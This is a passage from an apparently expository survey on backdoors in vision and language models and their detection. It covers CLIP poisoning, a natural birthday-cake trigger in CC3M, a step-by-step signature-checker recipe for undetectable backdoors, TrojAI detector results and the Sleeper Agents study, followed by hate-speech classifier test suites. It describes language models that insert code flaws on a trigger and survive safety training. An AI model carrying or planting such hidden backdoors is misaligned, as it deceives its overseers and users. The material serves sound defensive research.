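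|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 99.9% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Same patch, true captions | 97.1% | 71.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 97.7% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Barely visible warping | 99.9% | 96.6% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 99.9% | 88.4% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Repeating wave pattern | 99.7% | 97.3% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Three triggers, one class | 99.7% | 96.6% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
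| Three triggers, several classes | 98.7% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Detection was nearly perfect with the ResNet-50 and clearly weaker with the vision transformer. It was weakest for "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the chosen class, so no caption is false. On the transformer, all three scores had an AUC of about 70% for this attack. But the attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time there, so the model had barely learned the backdoor that was hardest to detect.

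The cartoon overlay is more worrying. It worked 95.8% of the time on the transformer, and SLOF and DAO detected it with AUCs of only 88.4% and 84.5%, compared with 99.7% for plain k-dist. But SLOF was slightly better than k-dist on clean-label poisoning, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know which score to use.

Huang and colleagues suggest always using a ResNet-50 for the search and then training any model on the cleaned data. This is sensible because the poisoned pairs are the same whichever model is used to find them. But it assumes that the ResNet-50 learns the backdoor, so the search could miss a trigger that only transformers learn.

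The results held up on other web data, though some were lower. On CC12M, SLOF reached 99.5% for the patch and 89.7% for the version with true captions. On RedCaps, a dataset of image-text pairs from Reddit, it reached 93.7% and 89.3%.

Two detectors designed for ordinary classifiers did worse and took longer. One of them, Cognitive Distillation, reached 97.2% on the patch but 48.7%, no better than guessing, when the captions were true. It took 11.2 hours to scan CC3M, compared with 15 minutes for the neighbour-based scores.

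### What the filter throws away

Poisoned pairs are so rare that even a detector with an AUC of 99.9% and a tiny false-alarm rate flags far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. Many of the links in CC3M were dead, so Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs. About 0.01% of these, or 230 pairs, were poisoned. A filter that discards 10% of the pairs removes about 230,000, or roughly 1,000 for every poisoned one.

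A defender who knew the ideal cut-off could do much better. With the ResNet-50 and the patch, catching 95% of the poisoned pairs means discarding 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750. In the clean-label case the figure is 11.2%, and with the transformer it is 79.1%. Nobody knows the ideal cut-off in practice, because finding it requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. Huang and colleagues found that discarding 1% was enough to stop the patch attack and that 5% generally stopped the other kinds of attack.

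Filtering did little harm to their models. Accuracy on ImageNet was 16.2% to 17.1% before filtering and 15.8% to 16.7% after. They attribute this to the amount of junk in web data. Many of the highest-scoring pictures in CC3M were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", paired with the captions of the missing pictures.

These models are very weak, though. OpenAI's best CLIP of 2021 reached 76.2% on the same test, and damage that would matter in a better model may not show up in one that gets five out of six pictures wrong. An outlier score also can't distinguish a poisoned picture from a genuine but unusual one. ImageNet mostly contains common subjects, so testing on it would reveal little about a loss of rare ones.

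The scan takes little compute. If the time grows in proportion to the data, the same four graphics processors could scan LAION-5B in about four weeks. Training takes more compute. The defender has to train one model to find the poisoned pairs and another on the remaining pairs, and training CLIP on CC3M once takes about 100 hours on one processor.

### 798 birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues then ran their detector on CC3M without planting anything and looked at the highest-scoring pictures by eye. Apart from the placeholders, they noticed many very similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than three times the 230 poisoned pairs that had been enough for a perfect patch attack.

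The wording suggests a set of stock icons, perhaps one for each age, that somebody uploaded with one description for all of them. Nothing indicates that anyone meant to attack a model. But the uploader's intent doesn't affect what a model learns from the pictures, and hundreds of similar pictures with one caption are much like what an attacker would plant.

The team suspected that models trained on these pictures had learned the cake as a trigger. To check, they used trigger reconstruction, a technique adapted from a 2019 detection method called Neural Cleanse. It looks for a single pattern that makes a model give one chosen answer whatever picture the pattern is added to. An altered picture x′ is a blend of the original x and the pattern Δ:

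x′ = m · Δ + (1 − m) · x

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the original pixel shows, and at 1 the pattern hides it completely. Starting from some initial mask and pattern, the search follows the model's gradients to make this total as small as possible:

−sim(f(x′), z) + α · |m| + β · (TV(m) + TV(Δ))

In the first term, f(x′) is the embedding of the altered picture and z is the embedding of the suspicious caption, so the term falls as the picture matches the caption better. The second term penalises a large mask. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The method resembles the gradient attacks in earlier sections, except that it has to find one change that works on all the photographs instead of a separate change for each. A backdoor makes that easy because the model has already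 learned to respond to such a pattern during training.

The search recovered a birthday-cake pattern. When the team added it to ImageNet test photographs, their own model gave the intended answer 92.38% of the time. They repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and the pattern from that search worked 98.92% of the time. The OpenCLIP model was trained on a different dataset, CC12M, so the cake images are probably not confined to CC3M.

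### How strong is the evidence?

A high success rate alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because gradient searches can often find a pattern that fools an ordinary model. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the search twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", which they had no reason to suspect. Those patterns worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time, far less often than the cake pattern.

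The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The search for the cake started from one of the cake pictures, with a mask that hid the whole photograph. The model's input was then just a birthday cake, and the search only had to shrink the mask without losing the match. The search for the shark started from random values and had to find a shark-like pattern first. ImageNet also has no class for birthday cakes, so the suspicious caption presumably served as an extra answer. Choosing "birthday cake" when a cake covers part of the photograph is not much of a mistake.

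Starting the shark search from a picture of a shark would have been a better control. Deleting the 798 pictures, training again and checking whether the cake pattern still works would be better still. The evidence for a real backdoor is good, since the number of copies is well above what a planted attack needs and the pattern works almost every time. But the cake result is less certain than the results for planted triggers, where the researchers knew what the trigger was.

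*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses a more thorough comparison for CLIP models adapted to a particular task. It reconstructs a trigger for every class and flags a class if its trigger is unusually easy to find and works unusually often. On one dataset of everyday objects, the trigger for the attacker's class succeeded 94.7% or 99.0% of the time, depending on the attack, and beat the best trigger for any other class by 66 to 73 percentage points. In a clean model, the same class's trigger succeeded 7.5% of the time and another class's reached about 34%. Success rates like the shark's are therefore normal in models without a backdoor.

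### Why nobody had noticed

CC3M came out in 2018, and researchers used it for years before anyone reported the cakes. The simplest reason is that nobody looks through all the data. At five seconds per pair, one person would need about 190 days of nonstop viewing to see all 3.3 million. Someone who did find a cake would see nothing wrong, because the picture matches the caption. The problem is the repetition, which shows up only when someone compares the pairs.

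Automatic checks don't help here either. A filter that scores how well a picture matches its text would pass the cakes. A program that removes exact copies would probably keep them, because the pictures are similar but not identical. Carlini and Terzis point out that such programs are meant to tidy data, not to secure it. The cakes would match the hashes that maintainers added after Carlini and colleagues' warning, because they are the original pictures. The search for hijacked domains would miss them too, because it looked for changes of ownership.

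Researchers who study backdoors also tend to treat CC3M as clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence against poisoning, acknowledged that poisoning such datasets is practical but assumed that its January 2022 copy was clean. This assumption can distort measurements. In Huang and colleagues' detection experiments, every pair they hadn't planted counted as clean, so a cake with a high score counted as a false alarm. In the experiments with 0.01% poisoning, CC3M's own suspicious pictures outnumbered the planted ones.

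This also means the catch rate for unplanted backdoors is unknown. The team found the cakes by looking at the top of a ranked list, and nobody knows how many other accidental triggers are further down. A group of 50 similar pictures might be too small to matter or large enough to control a rare class.

### When the training data is private

Anyone can search CC3M, but OpenAI has never published the 400 million pairs it used to train its CLIP models, so outsiders can test only the finished models. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner for this situation that searches for text triggers. It adds an artificial word to ordinary sentences and adjusts the word's embedding until it takes over the meaning of the whole sentence. In a backdoored model, the trigger word draws most of the model's attention, which makes the embeddings of the other words nearly alike.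 The scanner uses this similarity as a clue in its search.

The scanner found such a feature in OpenAI's official CLIP, although nobody is known to have planted one. The researchers treat these natural features as false alarms and filter them out by examining how the loss changes around them. On 3,600 models, some with planted backdoors and some without, the scanner reached an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the share of backdoors it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

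Whether a natural feature is a false alarm depends on what the tester wants to know. If a company wants to find out whether a supplier tampered with a model, it should ignore natural features. If it wants to know whether an outsider could control the model's answers, the origin of the feature doesn't matter, and the birthday cake counts as a fault.

### Could an informed attacker avoid the outlier test?

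Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about their detector. They added the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the training loss, so that the model learned the backdoor and learned to make those pictures look less isolated. Detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 99.86% to 100.0%. They argue that the training can only make the pictures look less isolated among one particular set of neighbours, while the detector draws a new random batch each time. They conclude that evading every possible batch is computationally infeasible.

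Other researchers have made similar statements about defences that later failed, such as the randomised ImageNet defence that Athalye and colleagues broke. One failed attack by the detector's own developers is weak evidence that no attack would succeed.

The test also assumed that the attacker controlled the victim's training. Someone who can only place pictures and captions on the web cannot add a term to the loss, but can choose the data freely. That choice matters, since true captions made the poisoned pairs harder to find with both encoders in the main results. An attacker could also try adding many poisoned pairs, so that the poisoned pictures no longer look isolated. When the team poisoned 10% of the pairs, SLOF's AUC fell to 63.0%, though comparing each picture with 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised it to 99.99%.

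Flooding a web dataset is probably too expensive to worry about. Huang and colleagues cite a cost of $10,000 for 0.1% of a web dataset. Carlini and colleagues' original figures are lower, at $1,000 for 0.12% of CC12M. But only 1.19% of CC12M's pictures were on expired domains, so buying those domains could not have produced a share of 5 or 10%.

It is less clear whether an attacker could use a small number of poisoned pairs that don't stand out. A backdoor has to pull every picture with the trigger towards the same answer, which isolates the poisoned pairs, so there may be a limit to how hard a strong backdoor can be to detect. The results for the transformer only partly support this. The clean-label attack was hard to detect and also weak, but the cartoon overlay was strong, and two of the three neighbour-based scores still detected it poorly. Theory offers no general guarantee of detection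 either, because researchers have constructed backdoors that provably resist it.

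## Backdoors designed to escape testing

Outlier filtering looks for clusters of odd training pictures, and trigger reconstruction uses a gradient search to look for a trigger pattern. A dishonest trainer who uses cryptography can avoid leaving either trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by querying the model. Yet detection tools often score well on backdoors that researchers plant the usual way, by poisoning the training data.

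### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor that approves any application with the right tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, and it sells those changes to customers.

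The mechanism relies on a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone check that an update really comes from the manufacturer. The signer has a secret key, which turns any message into a signature that fits only that message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The company builds and uses the backdoor like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier honestly.
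2. Generate a secret key and a public key.
3. Put a signature checker, which contains the public key, into the model next to the classifier. The checker treats a small part of each input as a possible signature and everything else as the message.
4. If the signature doesn't fit the message, the model gives the classifier's answer. If it fits, the checker takes over and gives the answer the company wants.
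5. To use the backdoor on any input, sign the message part with the secret key and write the signature over the small part.

A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the company could use the lowest bit of 512 of the 150,528 values to store a signature of the rest. This would change each value by at most 1 step out of 255, while the usual ImageNet budget allows changes of up to 4.

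A tester without the secret key would have to guess a valid signature. Gradients don't help, because the checker rejects an almost valid signature just as it does a random one. Trigger reconstruction fails too, because it searches for one pattern that works on every picture, and here each picture needs its own signature. Even a tester who has seen many working examples can't make a new one, whereas anyone who sees a patch trigger once can copy it.

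### Query access and full access

The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. A tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which covers any practical test when the key is large enough. If one-way functions exist, an efficient tester who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one will not find an input on which they differ. The two classifiers therefore have the same accuracy on every test set the bank could assemble.

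A tester with full access can read the network itself, which may reveal a signature checker but still doesn't help find a working trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the checker, but they show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so adding one needn't make a deep network deeper.

They also construct a backdoor that withstands full access, for a simpler kind of model. It has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. The classifier's answer is

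sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random weights and shift of unit i, and wᵢ is its trained weight. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

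Telling the backdoored weights from truly random ones would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, a client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

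Unlike the signature version, this backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to find the key and use the backdoor too. The proof covers only this network and a similar one with a different type of unit, and in both the first layer keeps its random starting weights. In practical networks, training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive that.

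### A model that looks robust

Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could use it, add the signature checker and deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial version. An attack suite such as AutoAttack would measure the same robust accuracy as for the model without the checker, although the true figure would be zero. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, and here it could be too high by as much as 100 percentage points.

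Certificates have the same limitation on the cosine networks. An efficient program that could prove the honest networks robust at the relevant distance would fail on the backdoored ones, so it could be used to distinguish the two kinds, which the proof rules out.

Users often train a purchased model a little further, but a backdoor can be built to survive this. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is exactly zero and gradient descent changes nothing. A user would probably notice, because the loss would never fall.

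Randomised smoothing is a better defence, because the added noise corrupts a plain signature. Clearing the lowest bit of every pixel value would disable the backdoor in the photograph example above. But a trainer who expects this can spread the signal over larger changes, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which lets the checker repair some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues can guarantee protection only when the noise is much larger than the change the backdoor needs, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

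The theorem has little to do with poisoned web data, because someone who can only put pictures and captions on the web can't insert a signature checker or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical tests for poisoned training data already exist. The theorem is a concern for people who download or buy finished models. Searching the training data won't help them, since the data can be clean.

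### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can't be detected, a user might try to make it harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser and a partly different team studied this approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), building on an old technique for handling faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at some large number as a clock does at 12, and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To work out 30 + 50, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 30 + 17, 50 − 17, and the sum of those two answers. The 17s cancel, so the result should be 80. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance that most of the runs were wrong is about 1%.

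The user doesn't need to know which sums the program gets wrong. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 30 + 50 would gain nothing, because the user hardly ever asks the program for that sum.

The trick depends on rebuilding the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Addition allows this, but there is no obvious way to tell whether a photograph shows a beagle from a model's answers about random other photographs. A second 2024 paper, by Christiano and others, describes the Goldwasser team as finding that such defences are statistically possible but computationally hard.

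*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when detection can work. It models the problem as a game. The attacker changes a function's answer on one special input, the trigger, while leaving the function the same almost everywhere else. The defender then receives the function and an input and has to say whether that input is the trigger. The trigger is drawn at random, which favours the defender because the attacker can't choose it. The signature backdoor breaks this rule because its trainer chooses which inputs will work.

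If computing power is unlimited, defending against a backdoor is about as hard as learning functions of the same kind from examples. Being able to learn them is enough for a defence, because the defender can train a fresh copy on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs. The trigger is so rare that it almost certainly won't be in the copy's training data, so if the two functions disagree on an input, that input may contain the trigger.

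Defence can be easier than learning when computing power is limited. One example is decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attacker who wants to change the answer for only a tiny share of inputs needs a very long chain of questions to single them out. Random inputs seldom reach the end of such a chain, so the defender can look for the backdoor by counting the questions an input goes through.

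Efficient defence is impossible for functions rich enough to allow obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but learn nothing useful from reading it. Large neural networks are probably rich enough in principle, since they can imitate almost any program. I know of no proof either way on whether ordinary training ever produces networks that look like obfuscated programs.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

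The largest set of measurements comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and has no access to the training data. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and research teams built tools to identify which models had them.

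In the early image rounds, the testers pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked on only one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that changed the tint of the whole picture. The testers also put triggers on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the exact combination.

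A gradient search can find a patch that fools a model with no backdoor, as Huang and colleagues saw with their great white shark, so a detector could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor. The testers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms were still a problem throughout the programme.

In each round, teams received a training set of models, labelled to show which had backdoors. NIST kept a test set and a holdout set on its own machines, where it ran each team's program with no network connection and no involvement from the team. The program examined one model at a time, sometimes with a few clean example inputs, and returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. The first round's training set had 1,000 models, but some later rounds provided only one clean model and one backdoored model.

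The two approaches that did best were *weight analysis* and *trigger inversion*, the programme's name for trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis computes statistics of the model's parameters, such as their averages and extremes, without running the model, and trains a second classifier on them to recognise backdoored models.

### Scores that depend on the round

The table shows AUC, this time for telling backdoored models from clean ones (guessing gives 50%). The weight-analysis column gives results for one team's method, and the last column gives the best trigger inversion result that Reese and colleagues list.

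| Models under test | Number in test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 75% | 93% |
| Agents in a simulated world, July 2023 | 238 | 99% | 100% |
| Agents in a randomised version of it, August 2023 | 296 | 95% | 100% |
| Malware detectors for Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 99% | 99% |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 72% | 71% |

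Most of these scores are excellent, but the teams had adapted their detectors to each round using labelled models of the same kind. Even with this adaptation, neither method scored well in the network-traffic round.

A simpler weight-analysis method feeds the raw weights into a linear classifier. It scored 96% on the object detectors of August 2022, which came in only two designs trained on one dataset, but seven versions of it scored only 51% to 56% on the more varied object detectors of February 2023.

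The method's performance also depends on the models' starting weights. If developers start from the same public model and train it a little further, a given weight plays much the same role in every copy, so the classifier can compare that weight across models. Networks trained from random starting weights have their units in arbitrary order, and the method scored only 54% on one such set of digit classifiers and 44% on a set of traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised these scores to 87% and 90%. But sorting lowered the score on some of the further-trained models, from 100% to 80% in one case, so a tester has to know how a model was trained before deciding whether to sort.

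NIST took detectors built for three rounds of image classifiers and ran them on the models from the other rounds. A detector from the team ARM-UCSD did well on its own round, December 2020, and poorly on the rounds before and after it. A team led by Purdue University did better over time, and by February 2021 it had detectors that worked on that round's models and on those from August 2020, with reasonable results on the round in between. The change from one round of image classifiers to another is mild compared with moving from images to text, which Reese and colleagues report took the teams significant extra work.

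In one experiment, changing the trigger hurt detection less. A detector trained on the sorted weights of networks with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, scored up to 99% on networks with the other. The experiment used only these two triggers and small networks that classified pictures of clothing.

Time also limits the search for triggers. Older methods needed about 50 hours to check one object detector, while NIST allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

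None of these scores contradicts Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, which concerns attackers who use cryptography. Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically secure backdoors for future work. They also exclude backdoors built into a network's structure, reasoning that a buyer can compare the structure with the published design. That comparison might reveal a crude signature checker, but a well-hidden one in a large network could be much harder to see.

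### Language models

In the first language-model round, in April 2024, four teams reached an AUC of 100%. The test set had only 12 models, so this is weak evidence that detection is solved. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and expect traditional detection to fail because there are too many possible inputs.

The backdoors in that round were also easier to find because each trigger phrase led to one fixed piece of text, and the training made the model unusually likely to complete such phrases. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. BAIT, the Purdue team's winning method, uses this tendency to search for the target text instead of the trigger. It adds each word in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same sentence almost every time. On 125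 language models, most of which its developers had prepared, BAIT averaged 98%, compared with 61% for older methods.

NIST later trained models whose backdoor did not produce a fixed text. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question. BAIT relies on a repeated sentence, so I expect it to do worse on these models.

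NIST also set a minimum strength for the backdoors it tested, and in the April 2024 round every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with a trigger that works much less often, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out because their backdoors were too weak. For an earlier round of question-answering models, AUC fell by less than 5 points in the median case, even though most of these backdoors were far weaker than the ones in the official test. For the language models, the four detectors with perfect scores on the official test did worse on the weak backdoors, and the worst of them did roughly as well as random guessing. Only 12 models with weak backdoors were available, but they differed from the official ones mainly in backdoor strength.

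Safety training may not remove a backdoor from a language model either. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues summarise, researchers trained models that behaved helpfully when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it was 2024. Other models gave hostile replies after a fixed string. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained away the written reasoning.

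Adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. One would expect this if the adversarial prompts provoke bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. The model then learns to behave well on near misses while still misbehaving on the exact trigger. A tester who checks only the training prompts would see the failures disappear and conclude that the model was fixed.

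Some of the newest work in the final report uses linear probes on the model's internal activations. Researchers record the activations on inputs that trigger the backdoor and on inputs that don't, then find the direction that separates the two groups. Probes on the first 40 models prepared for the April 2024 round had a median AUC of 99.3%. For most of the backdoors, the signal was nearly as strong after the fourth of the model's 32 layers as in later layers. The average AUC was 99.8% when the target text came straight after the trigger in training and 86.5% when it came later.

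The researchers trained these probes using each backdoor's trigger, which a real buyer would not know. The result is good evidence that a backdoor leaves a recognisable mark when it fires, but much weaker evidence that probes can find an unknown backdoor that has not fired yet.

Detectors also repeatedly found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. The birthday cakes in CC3M are a similar case.

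### How well removal works

In its last year, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the backdoor that a method removes by the share of ordinary ability that the model keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate, measured on inputs with the trigger. If a method cuts ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. For clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, the first factor is 1.

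On image classifiers, the research institute SRI reached a fidelity of 94% or 97% (the final report gives both figures). Its method learned to correct a model's internal activations using 288 labelled models from an earlier round. On language models, the best entry scored 52% and left the backdoors working 66% of the time on average.

The 52% fidelity is only nine points above the 43% that a method would score by doing nothing. The test had 21 models, and the published averages imply that nine of them were clean. Doing nothing would get full marks on those nine and zero on the other twelve. The example program that NIST supplied to the teams scored 45%.

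## Test suites for hate-speech and misinformation classifiers

A text classifier can fail on an ordinary sentence without any backdoor or attacker. In December 2020, Perspective, a Google service that websites use to find abusive comments, wrongly marked 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful. Many such classifiers are trained on online posts and comments, from which they can learn to treat certain words as hateful whatever the rest of the sentence means. Testers look for this problem with small sets of specially written sentences. They also reword texts automatically until the classifier changes its answer, and then have to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

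### Testing one ability at a time

Software engineers often test a program by giving it small inputs for which they know the right output, without looking at the code. This is called functional or behavioural testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

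- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known answers. A program that judges sentiment shouldn't call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter. Replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet about an airline should leave the answer the same.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its score more positive.

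The last two types need no labelled data, so testers can run them on any collection of tweets. For the first type, testers write templates such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", which the software fills in to produce "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research language models they had trained further on sentences from film reviews. The table gives the share of test cases each system failed.

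| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Opinion that has changed over time | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
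| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Ribeiro and colleagues picked these tests for publication because the failure rates were high, so the results don't measure how often the services failed in general. They still show how many failures an ordinary test set can hide. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, presumably because other words in those sentences usually indicated the right answer.

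The three commercial services passed a simple fairness test, always rating sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the services are fair, only that they aren't unfair enough to fail such an easy test.

### Bugs found with and without CheckList

Microsoft's sentiment team had tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets of negations and emojis, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. It found many bugs it hadn't known about, including some in abilities its own benchmarks covered, such as negation.

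A small experiment gives better evidence, because it had a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Each person had two hours, including instructions. Six worked without help, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template software. Participants then rated the severity of each failure on a five-point scale. A test counted as finding a bug if its rating was at least 3, "worth investigating and fixing".

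| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs, and most of the gain came from the list of what to test. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, a small difference for groups of six. Knowing what to test seems to have mattered more than testing it on many examples, at least in a two-hour session. The participants rated their own bugs, which might have inflated the counts, but someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

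The experiment measures how many bugs people found, but the total number of bugs is unknown. One rough yardstick is the set of 15 tests of the same simple type that Ribeiro and colleagues published for this task, each of which BERT or RoBERTa failed. Together, the 12 people who had the list of abilities came up with equivalents of almost all of these tests, plus some new ones. Since the average person with the full tools found only 6.2 bugs, a single tester probably misses more than half of what a dozen testers find together.

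### HateCheck

CheckList leaves the choice of tests to its users. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published a fixed set of hate-speech tests, *HateCheck*, that anyone can run on any English-language classifier. To choose the tests, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

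The suite has 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hateful text, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Some of the harmless texts express dislike of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, its commercial competitor SiftNinja, and two BERT models they had trained on public collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. The table shows the share of texts each classified correctly.

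| Texts | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless texts | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Direct threats | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Harmless negations ("No [group] deserves to die.") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
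| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate with digits in place of letters | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

SiftNinja correctly classified 96.2% of harmless negations, but it also let through 95.5% of direct threats, because it called nearly everything harmless. A score on one test therefore means little without the score on its counterpart. Overall averages can also mislead. Hateful texts make up 68.8% of the suite, so a program that called every text hateful would score higher than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

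The two BERT models differ mainly in the tweets they were trained on, but they made different errors. On sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned, the model trained on fewer tweets got 34.9% right when the group was women and about 70% for every other group. The other model was weakest on disabled people, at 37.1%. Gaps in the training data are a likely cause. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the failed tests, but warn that this might create new biases.

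*HateCheck* cautions that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. It tests each text alone, without the conversation around it. It leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and it can't keep up with new slang. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, so some of the tests that Perspective and SiftNinja did badly on in English are missing from the other languages.

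### Five moderation services in 2024

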